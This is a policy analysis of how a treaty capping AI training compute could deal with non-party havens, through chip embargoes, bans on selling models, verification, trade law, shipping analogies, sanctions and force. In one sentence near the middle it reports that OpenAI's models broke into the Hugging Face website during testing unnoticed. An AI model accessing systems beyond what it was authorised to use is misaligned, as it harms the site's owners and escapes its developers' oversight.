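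If China joins, as the MIRI draft intends, most of this problem disappears, and the parties would control nearly all chip production. If it doesn't, withholding American chips would still slow most non-parties for some years, but the treaty would give China, its main rival, a protected export market. A chip embargo on non-parties makes sense only after the United States and China have both joined, or if the parties accept that it will gradually stop working.

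The existing suppliers also have to keep up the embargo. The United States, which would have to lead it, changed direction twice in 2026. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and in November BIS tightened the rules on renting. Chatham House says such reversals leave allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unable to plan. An embargo would have to cover those countries' exports.

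### The American country quotas

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is the closest any government has come to a worldwide limit on chips by country. It was an American export rule, not part of a treaty, and BIS never enforced it. It is still worth a drafter's attention because it used quotas, whereas Article 4 uses bans.

The rule divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy almost without limit, while China and other countries under an arms embargo could buy almost nothing. Everyone else, including India and almost two dozen NATO members, got a quota. ArentFox Schiff puts it at 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 49,900 H100s. BIS would by default approve licences up to that amount and refuse them beyond it. A country that reached an agreement with the United States could double its quota.

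Every country got the same quota of 49,900 H100s, regardless of size. That was one H100 for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 30 in Trinidad and Tobago. A quota that size hardly restricts a small haven, since 49,900 H100s are enough for more than 380 simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^24 FLOP. Quotas for some 150 countries would also add up to about 7.5 million H100s, a large share of the world's leading AI chips. A treaty that allowed non-parties some chips for hospitals and banks would do better to set quotas by population or economic output and require that the chips go to monitored sites.

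Approved companies could go beyond the quota. A company with its headquarters in the United States or a close ally could get a general authorisation if it met security standards and kept at least half of its compute in the United States. It could put no more than a quarter of its compute outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that these chips did not count against the host country's quota. A company with two million H100-equivalents could therefore have put 140,000 in one small country, almost three times what the country itself could import.

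The rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025, dealt with stockpiling by counting exports against the quotas from 1 January, so nobody could gain by rushing an order through after reading it.

Oracle immediately called the rule the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry, and Nvidia lobbied hard against it. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit agency. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, until 19 November 2026, when BIS formally removed most of it in the same package as the new licence duties on renting.

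Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept the worldwide reach of a provision that applies American controls to advanced chips made in other countries with American technology. Without it, the United States would have much less control over chips made in Taiwan. Only the few other governments that host the supply chain's essential companies have comparable power over it. A treaty embargo would depend more on the support of those few than on how many countries signed.

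## Restricting the sale of models trained outside the agreement

An embargo leaves a haven with the chips it already has, and a few hundred of them are enough for a training run at the MIRI draft's limit. The parties can still put pressure on developers by banning the sale of models trained in non-party countries, and of online services that run on those models. A company that moved its training abroad would then lose the sales in party countries that were going to pay for the training.

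Some proposals also cover ordinary goods designed or made with the help of such a model. These goods raise the same difficulty as the circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvent, since nothing in the finished product shows how it was made.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed proposal. It calls for an International AI Organization that would inspect how states regulate AI and certify the states, not the companies, that meet a common standard. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states chips.

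To earn a certificate, a state might have to license any model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, any company that trains with more than a set amount of compute, and any data centre with more than about 1,000 AI chips. A licensed data centre could not sell compute to an unlicensed developer. The MIRI draft also sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP, but it would prohibit the runs that Trager and colleagues would license. An agreement that caps training runs could keep the certification system but require certified states to prohibit large runs instead of licensing them.

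The approach is modelled on civil aviation, where a United Nations agency audits each country's aviation regulator and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. Similarly, ports can detain ships from states with poor audits. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, puts countries with weak controls on public lists. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but add that its effect on money laundering itself is hard to assess. A certificate for AI could have the same weakness if it rewarded good laws that nobody enforced.

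Aircraft and ships are also easier to block than AI models. They have to land or dock, so a country that distrusts the foreign regulator can turn them away, whereas a model arrives as a file or as answers sent over a network.

Trager and colleagues would strengthen the system by certifying only countries that enforce the import ban. Governments would normally rather leave it to others to punish a country that breaks the rules. Under this condition the ban would apply automatically, and a government that exempted a friendly haven would risk losing its own certificate. The drawback is that if one of the largest markets left, others might follow. Trager, Kreps and Harack write in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major economies could start the scheme without waiting for the rest.

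Because the ban depends on where a model was trained, it also applies to developers that no attribution basis covers, such as one founded in a haven, if they want to sell in the parties' markets.

### What the parties would refuse

MIRI proposes a simpler measure, a ban on importing AI services developed in countries outside the agreement. This is partly because a developer that avoids the cost of the cap could undercut companies that obey it, and those companies would then lobby their governments against joining. A proposal by eva b on the forum LessWrong would have a coalition of middle powers restrict AI services from non-members. It cites as a precedent the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bars its parties from buying certain listed chemicals from countries outside the treaty.

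A third possibility is to refuse any model that took more compute than the cap allows, wherever the developer trained it. The three rules treat the same models differently:

| Model | Refuse AI developed in non-parties | Refuse AI from uncertified states | Refuse models above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small translation model from an uncertified non-party | refused | refused | admitted |
| Small model from a certified non-party | refused | admitted | admitted |
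| Model above the cap, trained in a haven by a company from State A | unclear | refused | refused |
| Model above the cap, trained secretly in a certified party | admitted | admitted | refused |

The entry is unclear because "developed in" could mean where the cluster is or where the company is based. A treaty should refer explicitly to the place of training.

The last rule fits a run cap best, since it bars exactly those models whose training would break the cap and does not affect small developers in poor countries. However, every seller of a large model would have to prove how much compute was used to train it. Certification could reduce that burden, because the parties could accept a certified regulator's confirmation and ask for detailed proof only from sellers elsewhere.

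A cap on each state's stock of chips needs a different rule, because the total FLOP used to train a model does not show whether its developer used chips beyond a state's allowance. The parties would have to bar the sale of large models trained on chips that do not count toward any state's allowance.

### Laws that already reach foreign developers

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign companies if people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

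The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and request that developers restrict, withdraw or recall them. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers would be useful under a compute cap, but the Act gives no grounds for using them to enforce one. It doesn't make a model unlawful because of where its developer trained it or how much compute the training took. The 10^25 threshold only brings extra duties, and it is ten times the MIRI limit. Enforcing a treaty's cap this way would require amending the Act to make training in breach of the cap a reason to withdraw a model. The nearest precedent is a recital in the Act under which developers should respect EU copyright rules wherever they train their models, although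 recitals only guide how courts read a law.

Few other governments have a law they could adapt so easily. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that seventeen of the twenty define the models they regulate, but only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold for a property of the model itself. The other fifteen use a written description or the kind of content a model produces, so their regulators have no number to compare with a cap.

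China already requires developers, foreign or domestic, to submit a model to the Cyberspace Administration of China and show that it meets the country's content rules before offering it to the public. The same application could include a compute declaration.

### The carbon border charge

The EU also regulates imports based on how they were made. Since 1 January 2026, its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism has charged importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity a price for carbon dioxide emissions that matches what European factories pay, so that production doesn't move to countries where emitting is free. Importers can owe different amounts on two identical steel bars if one came from a dirtier furnace.

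The importer declares the emissions for each tonne, and an accredited verifier must have checked the producer's figures. If there are no verified figures, the importer pays on a default value, which is an average for the exporting country plus a mark-up. Suppose that the default for a type of steel is 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne and the carbon price is €75. An importer without proof owes

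2.4 × €75 = €180

for each tonne, before a deduction for the free permits that European producers still receive. A producer that can prove emissions of 1.8 tonnes lowers the bill to €135, so it has a reason to let the verifier in. A producer that emits 3 tonnes would owe €225 if it proved its figure, and will keep quiet. The default therefore has to be close to the worst case, or the worst producers will hide behind it.

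The charge also has something like certification, in that it exempts goods from Switzerland because the Swiss carbon market is linked to the European one. It has a gap further down the supply chain, where a foreign car maker can use dirty steel and pay no carbon charge when the car enters the EU. In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the charge to about 180 products made largely of steel or aluminium.

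### Declaring where training took place

A compute rule could begin with the same kind of declaration. The seller would state the total FLOP, the training sites and dates, the companies that owned and ran the clusters, and any earlier models used to build the new one. The AI Act already requires developers to document the compute and training time, but not the location.

A developer may train a model in several countries, doing the main run in one, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in another, and generating artificial training data in a third. Customs officers usually assign a product to the country where it last underwent a substantial transformation. If the parties copied that test, a developer could do 8 × 10^25 FLOP in a haven, finish the model with 10^25 FLOP in a party and sell it as a domestic product. The declaration should therefore cover every stage, and the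 ban should apply if any large stage took place in a non-party.

### Checking the declaration

Regulators can start by comparing a model's declared training compute with what the developer's cluster could have supplied. Suppose a company declares that it trained a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the MIRI limit, in thirty days on 5,000 H100s. On the MIRI draft's assumptions, the run needed 250,000 chip-hours, or 7% of the 3.6 million available. The remaining chip-hours would be enough for twelve runs at the limit.

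The regulator then has to find out what the other chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of its jobs, verifiers confirm the entries, and the owner shows that the chip-hours not accounted for are too few for a violation. Verifiers could confirm entries by rerunning some of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust.

Small verification errors matter a lot under a low cap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a small fraction of the world's AI compute could fall within the checks' margin of error. If verifiers could account for a site's 10,000 H100s only to within 5%, the 500 chips in doubt could do almost 4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, nearly four times the MIRI limit.

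According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), outsiders also cannot verify a model by retraining it and checking that they get the same file, because there is no single correct result to compare it with. The remaining option is to attest the process, which means collecting evidence that the developer followed a particular procedure under controlled conditions.

Researchers are building tools to document how a model was trained. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes claims that a developer signs and attaches to a digital fingerprint of the finished model, so that a buyer can confirm the claims belong to that exact file. They cover the data, code, software environment, training settings, type of chip, and start and end times. They don't include the number of chips, the total FLOP or the site, which regulators would need to enforce a cap. A signature also proves only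 who made a claim and that nobody has altered it since.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) avoids part of that problem by having a separate platform run the training and issue the signed record, so the regulator doesn't have to rely on the developer's own account. The prototype handles only classification and regression on tables and images, which is far from training a large language model. A developer in a haven would also have to agree to train on someone else's platform.

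The strongest evidence would come from the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that keep verifiable records of training, and suggests that verifiers could use the records to check claims about a model's design or the techniques behind it. Doing this without exposing the developer's secrets is still an open problem. The older chips in a haven would not have these devices.

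Even a perfect training record is useful only if it belongs to the model being sold. A customer who uses a model over the internet sees its answers but not its weights, so a seller could present the records of a small, lawful model and serve a larger one. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model inside a protected area of the chip that can confirm which weights are in use, but they doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a determined state.

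Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of verification methods would need years of research before anyone could use them. Newer signing tools do little to change this for a cap, because they mainly protect buyers against someone who swaps or alters a file, while enforcing a cap means dealing with a developer that lies about its own training.

### When proof is missing

While the checks are in this state, what the parties do when proof is missing matters more than the proof itself. If a seller can't show how it trained a model, the parties could presume that the model broke the cap and block its sale. The seller would then have to persuade the regulator otherwise, and a haven that kept its records secret would harm its own developers by making that harder.

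Applied to everything, this default would shut out a two-person company with a spelling checker. A size limit would prevent that. For the usual kind of language model, a common approximation is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training data

where a token is a word or part of a word. Suppose regulators assume 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta used for its Llama 3 models in 2024. A model with 7 billion weights then comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, under the MIRI limit, and one with 70 billion comes to about 6 × 10^24, well over it. The parties could admit the first without papers and ask for proof of the second. The estimate needs adjusting for models that use only some of their weights for each token, and developers can train small models on far more data.

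Anyone can count the weights of a model whose developer has published them. For a model behind an online service, the regulator would have to estimate the compute from how well the model performs, and that estimate can be far off. In a December 2025 analysis, the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggested that, for developers catching up with the frontier, the compute needed for a given capability might fall sixtyfold each year, rather than the threefold that Scher and colleagues estimate. At the slower rate, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP last year would need 3 × 10^24 this year, which is over the MIRI limit. At the faster rate, it would need less than 2 × 10^23, which is within the limit.

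The rule also needs a starting date, because companies already use models above the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, was trained with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Exempting models that were public before the treaty's text became known would be simple to administer, since a model's public release is evidence of its age.

### Open weights and their descendants

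The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. A White House official accused Moonshot of training K3 in Thailand. If that is true, a sales ban would cover models like K3. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), US officials then considered measures against Chinese models, including an emergency order restricting transactions and a ban on government use. In response, 179 AI companies asked the administration not to restrict open-weight Chinese models. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them.

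Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A party could still forbid its cloud companies to host the model and its banks to use it, and most large businesses would obey. This would cost the developer some revenue, but anyone who wanted to use the model still could.

Companies can also adapt open-weight models into new ones. Suppose a developer in a haven publishes a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and a company in a treaty country adapts it to medical questions with another 10^22. If the company declares only its own training, it reports one hundredth of the MIRI limit. The treaty should also count the compute of every model the new one was built from, for a total of just over 10^26. The AI Act is a poor guide here because, under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses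 more than a third of the original compute. The medical company would have few duties, and the original developer would be in the haven, outside the agreement.

Regulators would have to make commercial sellers keep records of which models they built their products from. A list of banned files wouldn't be enough, because even a small adaptation changes a file's fingerprint.

A model's ancestry is harder to establish when it was trained on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. US officials accused Moonshot of distilling a model from Anthropic. Moonshot denied this, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought the Anthropic model had come out too late to have had much effect. The question was open to argument even though the alleged source model belonged to an American company. If the source model were in a haven, the parties to the agreement would have even less evidence.

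### Resale through a company in a party

A software firm in State A could sell an accounting program that sends its customers' questions to a model in a haven. The customers would see only the firm's name. The parties can deal with this by requiring the last seller in their territory to declare which model its product uses. The AI Act's rule on output is an example of how to write this into law.

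Extending the restriction to everything a banned model helped to make would be much harder to enforce, since an engineer might have used the model only to check one calculation for a bridge. It would be more realistic to cover products that run on the model or send requests to it, and to leave out goods merely designed with it. Companies could then still use a banned model privately and sell the results, such as new drugs. The founder of DeepSeek also runs a hedge fund, which could profit from a better model without selling access to it.

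### Developers that need customers, and states that don't

A sales ban deters a forbidden run by making it unprofitable, so it works better the more money the developer has to recover. A 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP needs $4 million of chips, which customers in the haven and other countries outside the agreement might cover. The chips for a run of 10^27 FLOP cost about $4 billion, and few companies would spend that without access to the American, European or Chinese market. The ban is therefore most effective against the largest runs, which are also the ones that satellites can find.

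A government that wants a model for its army or intelligence service doesn't need to sell it, so the ban gives the government no reason to stop training it. Trager and colleagues leave such systems out of their proposal because they expect military AI to need separate rules. A government can also cover a local company's losses, which would let a company that looks commercial ignore the ban.

The harm may also come before any sale. Just Security reports that OpenAI's models broke into the website Hugging Face during testing in July 2026, and that OpenAI did not notice while it was happening. A ban on selling the models would not have prevented this. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement has to stop people from training dangerous systems in the first place, because controlling how people use finished models would require more intrusive checks.

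The ban can prevent such harm only by discouraging the training run, so the developer has to know about the ban beforehand and believe that it will last. Given the letter about Chinese models, a developer could reasonably expect companies in the parties to lobby for an exception once its model was cheap and popular. The ban would be more credible if lifting it for a particular model required a vote of all the parties.

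### The objection from trade law

A haven that belongs to the WTO could complain that the ban discriminates against its companies. The WTO's rules on goods (GATT) might cover a model sold as part of a device, but access over the internet looks more like a service, which falls under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). GATS has the same rule of equal treatment as GATT. It also restricts how members can limit foreign suppliers in sectors they have promised to open, and many members have opened computer services. Trager and colleagues say it is debatable whether trade law applies to AI at all, but assume that it does.

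Like GATT, GATS also has an exception for measures necessary to protect life and health. To decide whether a measure is necessary, WTO judges weigh the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim and how much it restricts trade, and then ask whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect import controls to pass if they follow agreed international standards and reduce the risk.

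A haven could fairly reply that the ban contributes little if people can download the same model for free. It could also point to Just Security's own proposal, which looks like a less restrictive alternative because it would admit any model, Chinese or American, that passed tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. The parties could answer that testing the finished model comes too late to prevent an accident during training and can't enforce a limit on compute.

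In the most similar case, Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws against online betting at the WTO. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals, but the United States still lost because it had not shown that it applied the same prohibition to American companies that took remote bets on horse races. A ban on every model above the cap, including those made by parties to the agreement, would therefore be much easier to defend than a ban on all models from non-parties.

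The usual reply to these objections is the security exception, which lets a WTO member take any action "it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". As with the embargo on chips, WTO panels have claimed the right to review how governments use the exception. It also applies only in listed circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations, and a chatbot from a friendly country doesn't easily fit these.

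A separate clause protects measures a state takes to meet its obligations under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace and security. The ban would therefore have its firmest legal basis in a Security Council resolution requiring states to refuse models trained in breach of the cap. The United States and China could propose such a resolution if both had joined the agreement, but Russia, Britain or France could veto it.

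## Dealing with the host governments

An embargo puts pressure on chip suppliers and a sales ban puts pressure on developers, but only the host government can get inspectors into a data centre in a haven. A treaty it hasn't joined can't oblige it to do so. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs other treaties, an agreement creates neither duties nor rights for a state without that state's consent. The legal commentary *Article 34 General rule regarding third States* traces the rule to the sovereignty and independence of states, and adds that it isn't absolute.

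A host can accept a single duty in writing without joining the whole treaty. A treaty rule can also become customary law, which binds states generally. But that takes years of wide practice, and a state that objects throughout can stay exempt. The quickest route is the UN Security Council. Every UN member has promised in the UN Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, so those decisions bind even states that never signed the treaty. In 2004 the Council adopted Resolution 1540, which orders every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. A resolution on compute could order every state to license clusters above a certain size. But many governments were slow to carry out Resolution 1540, and a haven could pass the law and not enforce it.

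Without a resolution, the host owes the parties nothing under the cap and so can't breach it. International law lets a state answer a breach with acts that would otherwise be illegal, but the parties can't claim that right here. They may still take unfriendly steps that are already legal, such as refusing to sell chips, cutting aid or denying visas. In 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that the American trade embargo and aid cuts did not break the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. The United States still lost on the embargo, because it had signed a friendship treaty with Nicaragua that promised open trade. Drafters should therefore check what the parties have already promised each likely haven.

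A host government may also have duties to other states, whether or not it has agreed to a cap. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights. If a model running in a haven broke into foreign hospitals' computers, and the government ignored the warnings, the victims' governments would have a claim. They would have no such claim over a training run that had harmed nobody.

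### Ships that choose their country

Shipping has had a haven problem for about a century. Every ship needs a nationality, and on the high seas, with few exceptions, only the flag state, where the ship is registered, may enforce rules aboard. Many owners therefore register in a country with low fees and light rules, under what critics call a flag of convenience. These countries run "open registries", which accept ships whose owners have no connection with the country.

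The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but doesn't define one. A 1986 United Nations convention tried to define it. Flag states would have had to ensure that their own nationals took part in owning or crewing the ships, and that someone in the country was accountable for the ships. The convention needed 40 states with a quarter of the world's tonnage, but about fifteen joined and it never took effect. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ruled, in a case about the tanker *Saiga*, that other states can't reject a registration because they think the link is missing.

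At the start of 2026, Greek, Chinese and Japanese companies owned the largest shipping fleets, while the largest ship registries were in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency. Those three small countries had registered about 45% of the world's carrying capacity. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* lists only 789 ships under the Greek flag, compared with about 5,400 under Liberia's.

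The 1986 convention failed partly because the states that profited from loose registration had little reason to ratify it. A compute treaty that defined the link between a company and its home state would fail in the same way if it needed the havens' signatures. The parties can avoid this by adopting the definition among themselves.

### Remedies that went round the flag state

A government that has no authority over a Liberian ship at sea can inspect it in port, because the port is its own territory. In 1982 a group of European maritime authorities agreed in Paris to inspect foreign ships to a common standard and share the results. In roughly 4% of inspections, inspectors find serious defects and detain the ship until the owner repairs it. A ship that has been detained repeatedly and sails under a badly rated flag can be banned from all the region's ports.

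The Paris group also rates the flags, traditionally on white, grey and black lists. It treats 7% as a normal detention rate and asks whether a flag's record over three years differs from that by more than chance. A flag with N inspections goes on the black list if its detentions exceed

0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)

and on the white list if they stay below the same formula with both plus signs changed to minus signs. With 1,000 inspections, 84 detentions put a flag on the black list and 56 or fewer put it on the white list.

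Shipping treaties also cover ships from states that haven't joined. The main convention on pollution from ships, for example, requires its parties to apply the rules to visiting ships from non-parties as far as necessary to ensure that those ships get "no more favourable treatment". These ships have to meet the standard to use the parties' ports even though their flag states haven't agreed to it, so owners gain little from choosing a flag outside the convention.

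Since 2010 the EU has applied similar pressure to governments that tolerate illegal fishing. It issues a "yellow card" as a warning and opens talks. If these fail, it issues a "red card", which bans the country's fish from the EU market. Thailand, which had a large seafood industry to protect, got a yellow card in 2015 and had it lifted in 2019 after rewriting its fisheries laws and tracking its boats. Cambodia, which sold Europe very little, got a red card in 2014 and still had it a decade later.

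Open registries have improved. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the International Chamber of Shipping gave the five largest at most one bad mark each on its 19 criteria. The Chamber represents shipowners, so it isn't disinterested, but its criteria include port inspection results. Owners lose money when inspections delay their ships, so they have good reason to avoid a flag that inspectors distrust. A compute haven that attracts large, respectable customers might improve in the same way, since those customers would care about its reputation.

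### Tankers without a real flag

The war in Ukraine has tested the system on owners who don't care about reputation. Russia exports much of its oil in a "shadow fleet" of ageing, poorly insured tankers that get round Western sanctions. Some of these fly false flags, meaning they claim a registration that no state has given them. *Flags of inconvenience* (2025), from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, counted 113 such vessels in the first nine months of 2025, carrying 13% of the shadow fleet's Russian oil. The most common false flag was Malawi's, although Malawi has no coast and no ship registry, according to GTR's *Russian vessels using false flags to transport billions worth of sanctioned oil*.

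The real registries had come under pressure. By September 2026 Barbados and Palau had removed every sanctioned shadow tanker, and Panama had cut the number on its registry by almost two-thirds, according to Kyiv Independent's *Europe's crackdown halves shadow fleet ships sailing under false flags, report says* (2026). The Comoros and Gambia registered fewer shadow tankers after the EU sanctioned the company that managed their registrations, according to The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched* (2026).

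A ship that loses its flag is stateless, and any navy may board a ship it reasonably suspects of being stateless. In February, Schuler (2026) reported nine interdictions of such tankers in just over eight weeks. Western navies and coastguards had detained at least 23 falsely flagged shadow tankers since December 2024, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting. The number of falsely flagged tankers in the shadow fleet fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 in June 2026.

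The fall is less of a success than it looks, because 107 tankers moved to the Russian register between January 2025 and June 2026. Warships can't board them as stateless, and Russia offers state-backed insurance and sometimes naval escorts, according to The Maritime Executive's *Your Papers, Please* (2026). Other ships moved to Equatorial Guinea's register, which reopened in 2026 and soon had more than 50 ships with Russian safety certificates. Worldwide, the number of ships flying false flags rose from 529 in April to 587 in November, according to International Maritime Organization (the UN's shipping agency) counts reported in Schuler's *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (2026). Those counts cover every kind of ship and trade, so they don't contradict the fall among Russian tankers.

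Pressure on small hosts worked within months, but the ships then moved to other small hosts or to Russia, which couldn't be pressured. Clusters would move more slowly than ship registrations because a new host needs power and a building, so the parties would have more time to press each new host. But a great power outside the agreement could protect clusters as Russia came to protect tankers. Somewhat reassuringly, Russia added only three ships in June, and RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* suggests that it is reluctant to take in the whole fleet, which it would have to answer for.

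### What a cluster needs from outside

Port inspection works because a ship has to keep coming back, sometimes every few days. A cluster never calls at a port. The parties have to use whatever else it needs from them:

| What the cluster needs | How often | What happens if the parties refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement chips and parts | every few years, parts more often | capacity shrinks slowly |
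| Software and updates | often, but old versions keep working | little at first |
| Paying customers | every day | a rental business fails, but a state's own project doesn't |
| Loans and insurance | when building and refinancing | large projects stall |
| Foreign engineers | throughout | large projects slow down |

Customers and lenders are the closest equivalent to a port in shipping, because a commercial data centre can't operate for long without them. But a cluster of 130 chips can train for 90 days without anything in the table, provided it already has its chips and staff. The shipping remedies therefore transfer well to a stock cap or a high run cap, but poorly to a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

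Equal treatment carries over best to compute havens because it needs no cooperation from the host government. A country in the agreement can require any foreign data centre that serves its residents to meet the same reporting rules as its own data centres, as it requires visiting ships to meet its pollution rules. A data centre that refuses to report would lose those customers.

The sanctions on the company behind the Comoros and Gambia registrations are also worth copying. Small countries often hire foreign firms to run their registries. Even the Marshall Islands' registry is run from Virginia by a private company. A small haven would probably hire foreigners to run its power station, data-centre park or licensing office, and the parties could govern or sanction those contractors without acting against the host government.

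### What the parties can offer

The parties should start by offering host governments benefits for joining, which raises few legal objections. MIRI proposes giving members access to the coalition's clusters for socially useful work and giving poorer countries technical help. Monitoring is a heavier burden for small economies, so the founding members would do the most expensive early work themselves. Members could also keep their own chips under supervision.

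These offers only have to replace the extra income a host would get from uncapped compute, as long as its data center can go on renting out supervised compute. Suppose a host has 50,000 H100-equivalents that rent for $2 an hour, and its treasury and power company collect a tenth of the revenue. The rent comes to $876 million a year, so the host gets about $88 million. If customers would pay 50% more for uncapped compute, the host would get about $131 million. The parties would then need to make up a difference of about $44 million a year.

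Paying hosts may encourage other governments to threaten to become havens. The parties can limit this by publishing one payment formula for all countries of similar size and income, and by paying for something they can check, such as inspectors' access. A government that wanted more would then have to dispute the formula rather than escalate its threat. The formula would also have to cover countries with no chips, because paying only those that have already built a cluster would encourage others to build one.

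Some hosts might accept the rules but be unable to join, for diplomatic or domestic reasons. They could promise in writing to follow the rules and admit inspectors, and in return receive a trade exemption like the one the Montreal Protocol gave compliant non-parties. Taiwan has a similar arrangement for nuclear material. It is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its facilities under an agreement that also includes the United States.

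The parties could add an observer's seat, so that a cautious government could see how inspections worked before accepting them. The MIRI draft has no such seat. Its governing council may invite other states into its discussions only if they are already parties.

### Ratings and warnings

If offers fail, the parties can rate the host publicly. The Paris formula for rating ships' flags would be a poor model, because it needs many inspections. A flag can't get onto the white list with fewer than 50, even if inspectors detain none of its ships. A haven with four large clusters would never produce enough cases, and one that admits no inspectors would produce none.

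A checklist would work better. The parties could ask whether the host publishes a register of large data centres, answers questions about a particular site within 30 days, requires operators to know their customers, and lets inspectors visit when satellite images raise doubts. Outsiders can check each of these without access to the clusters. Similarly, BIS already considers a country's cooperation when it decides on chip licences.

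A rating matters only if others act on it. For example, banks could charge more for loans to data centres in a badly rated country, and suppliers could ask buyers there for more proof of their plans. The rating body would also need some independence from the governments with the largest AI industries, or hosts would see a low rating as an attempt to send their customers to American or Chinese competitors.

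The EU's cards add a useful warning step, in which the host learns what it must change and by when before it faces any penalty. A compute version could give a host six months to close or declare a suspect cluster, and freeze chip sales to it in the meantime so that it couldn't stock up.

### Trade, visas and sanctions

The next steps cost the parties money too. Scher and colleagues list trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans, followed by an appeal to the Security Council. Visa bans are cheap and can be limited to the officials who license a forbidden cluster and the people who manage it. Broad trade sanctions hurt people who have nothing to do with AI, and the harm may be severe in a poor country.

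Sanctions have a mixed record. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer and colleagues studied 204 cases and judged 34% at least partly successful, including about half of those that sought a modest change of policy. Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five, because force or some other cause better explained the result in many of the others. Closing one data centre is a modest aim, so the higher success rate is more relevant, though Pape's criticism applies to it too.

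The two cases that MIRI cites as models are discouraging. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested nuclear weapons, and Scher and colleagues concede that heavy sanctions did not stop it. Iran accepted limits in 2015 in exchange for sanctions relief, but the deal later broke down. A government that believes advanced AI is vital to its survival would probably behave more like North Korea than like Panama. Sanctions are better suited to a host that is motivated by income.

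### Sabotage and force

Article XII of the MIRI draft goes further than sanctions. It authorises parties to take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing clusters, and military strikes on AI hardware, against parties and non-parties alike. Scher and colleagues surround these with conditions:

- There must be credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence or is about to start.
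- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and a last resort except in an emergency.
- The acting state must publish what it is targeting and what would make it stop.
- It may not use the action to seize territory or change a government.
- The governing council reviews each action afterwards.

One of the draft's definitions weakens the first condition. If a developer trains a model above the draft's limits without authorisation, the draft presumes that the aim is superintelligence. Under a literal reading, credible evidence that a start-up in a haven was doing a run just over 10^24 FLOP, on chips worth about $4 million, would be enough to meet this condition for using force. The proportionality requirement should prevent a strike in that case. A treaty would be safer if it dropped the presumption for decisions about force and required separate evidence of the danger.

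The council's review is also weak because the United States and China could probably each veto a finding against themselves. A panel of judges from other parties would be a better reviewer, but neither country is likely to accept one.

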